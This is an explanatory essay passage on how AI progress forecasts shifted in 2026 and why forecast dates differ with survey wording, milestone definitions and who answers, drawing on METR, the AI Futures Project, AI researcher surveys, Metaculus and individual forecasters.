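The project's forecasts changed a lot in November 2026, although its milestones stayed the same. They changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the probability of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive.

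Their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher, the milestone that covers all of AI software research, changed accordingly. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that AI would reach the level of top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

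Several simpler calculations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The median became later when they also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most of the runs had. The new dates depend on METR's estimate of the total speedup, which has a wide range, so uncertainty about the present is still the largest known source of doubt about them.

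### The same event in different words

People may think about even an exact definition in different ways. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

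This result is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment. This can't be the explanation if respondents followed their instructions, which for both questions were to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but point out that the questions differed in other ways. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps "every task" seems abstract to people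 who haven't just thought about specific jobs, such as a surgeon's.

The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked for a date. Some respondents gave the chance that, within 10, 20 or 50 years, machines would be able to do every task, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Others gave the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% or 90%, and they put the 50% point 17 years away. Both groups had the same definition, so a better one could not have closed the gap.

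The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, after much more progress, using a definition that states the comparator, the share of tasks and the cost. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to a 62.5% chance under that assumption (50% divided by 80%). The experts reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 under the assumption, so their unconditional median is probably in the late 2050s. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes them sound more confident than they are.

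A forecast can depend more on who answers than on how the threshold is worded. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises an earlier survey whose participants gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That threshold is stricter than the institute's 90%, yet the date is twenty years earlier. The participants chose to take a survey about AI progress, and probably included many people who already expected it to be fast.

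### Successive milestones

Comparing one group's dates for different milestones avoids that problem. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected a system that could pass Barnett's tests to arrive in October 2033. Barnett's question page showed at the time that they expected a "weakly general" system, which had a separate, easier question, in August 2027. Choosing "general" over "weakly general" therefore moved the date by about six years. Over the next five months, news about AI brought the date for Barnett's question forward by only about one year, to September 2032. News has had a much larger effect since 2020, when the site's median was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues.

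Kokotajlo's milestones are much closer together. In April 2026 his median for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder was the middle of 2028. In August he gave even odds that the superhuman AI researcher, which has to do all of AI software research and not just the coding, would arrive by the end of 2028. He thinks AI will get from one milestone to the next in months because automated coding will speed up everything after it. Which milestone is called the threshold makes little practical difference to someone with that view, but a large difference to someone who thinks AI will take a decade to get from coding to the rest of research.

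Lifland works with the same definitions and much of the same evidence, but his April median for the Automated Coder was two years later, in mid-2030. The AI Futures Project guesses that the biggest reason for the gap, outside the model, is a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading, which sharper definitions can't resolve.

Most public forecasts differ in both who made them and what they predict. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly the mental abilities of a typical person, at over 50% before 2028, and that his provisional estimate was 65%. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

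Erdil does seem to expect slower progress than many people in the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* traces much of the disagreement between Erdil and Lifland to whether higher benchmark scores bring AI correspondingly closer to human level. It also found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so their records don't yet favour either side. But we can't tell how far apart Legg and Erdil are by comparing Legg's 65% with Erdil's 20%, because the two forecasts use different thresholds. AI could match a typical person at most mental work in 2027 and not be able to do every job until 2040, in which case both would have been right.
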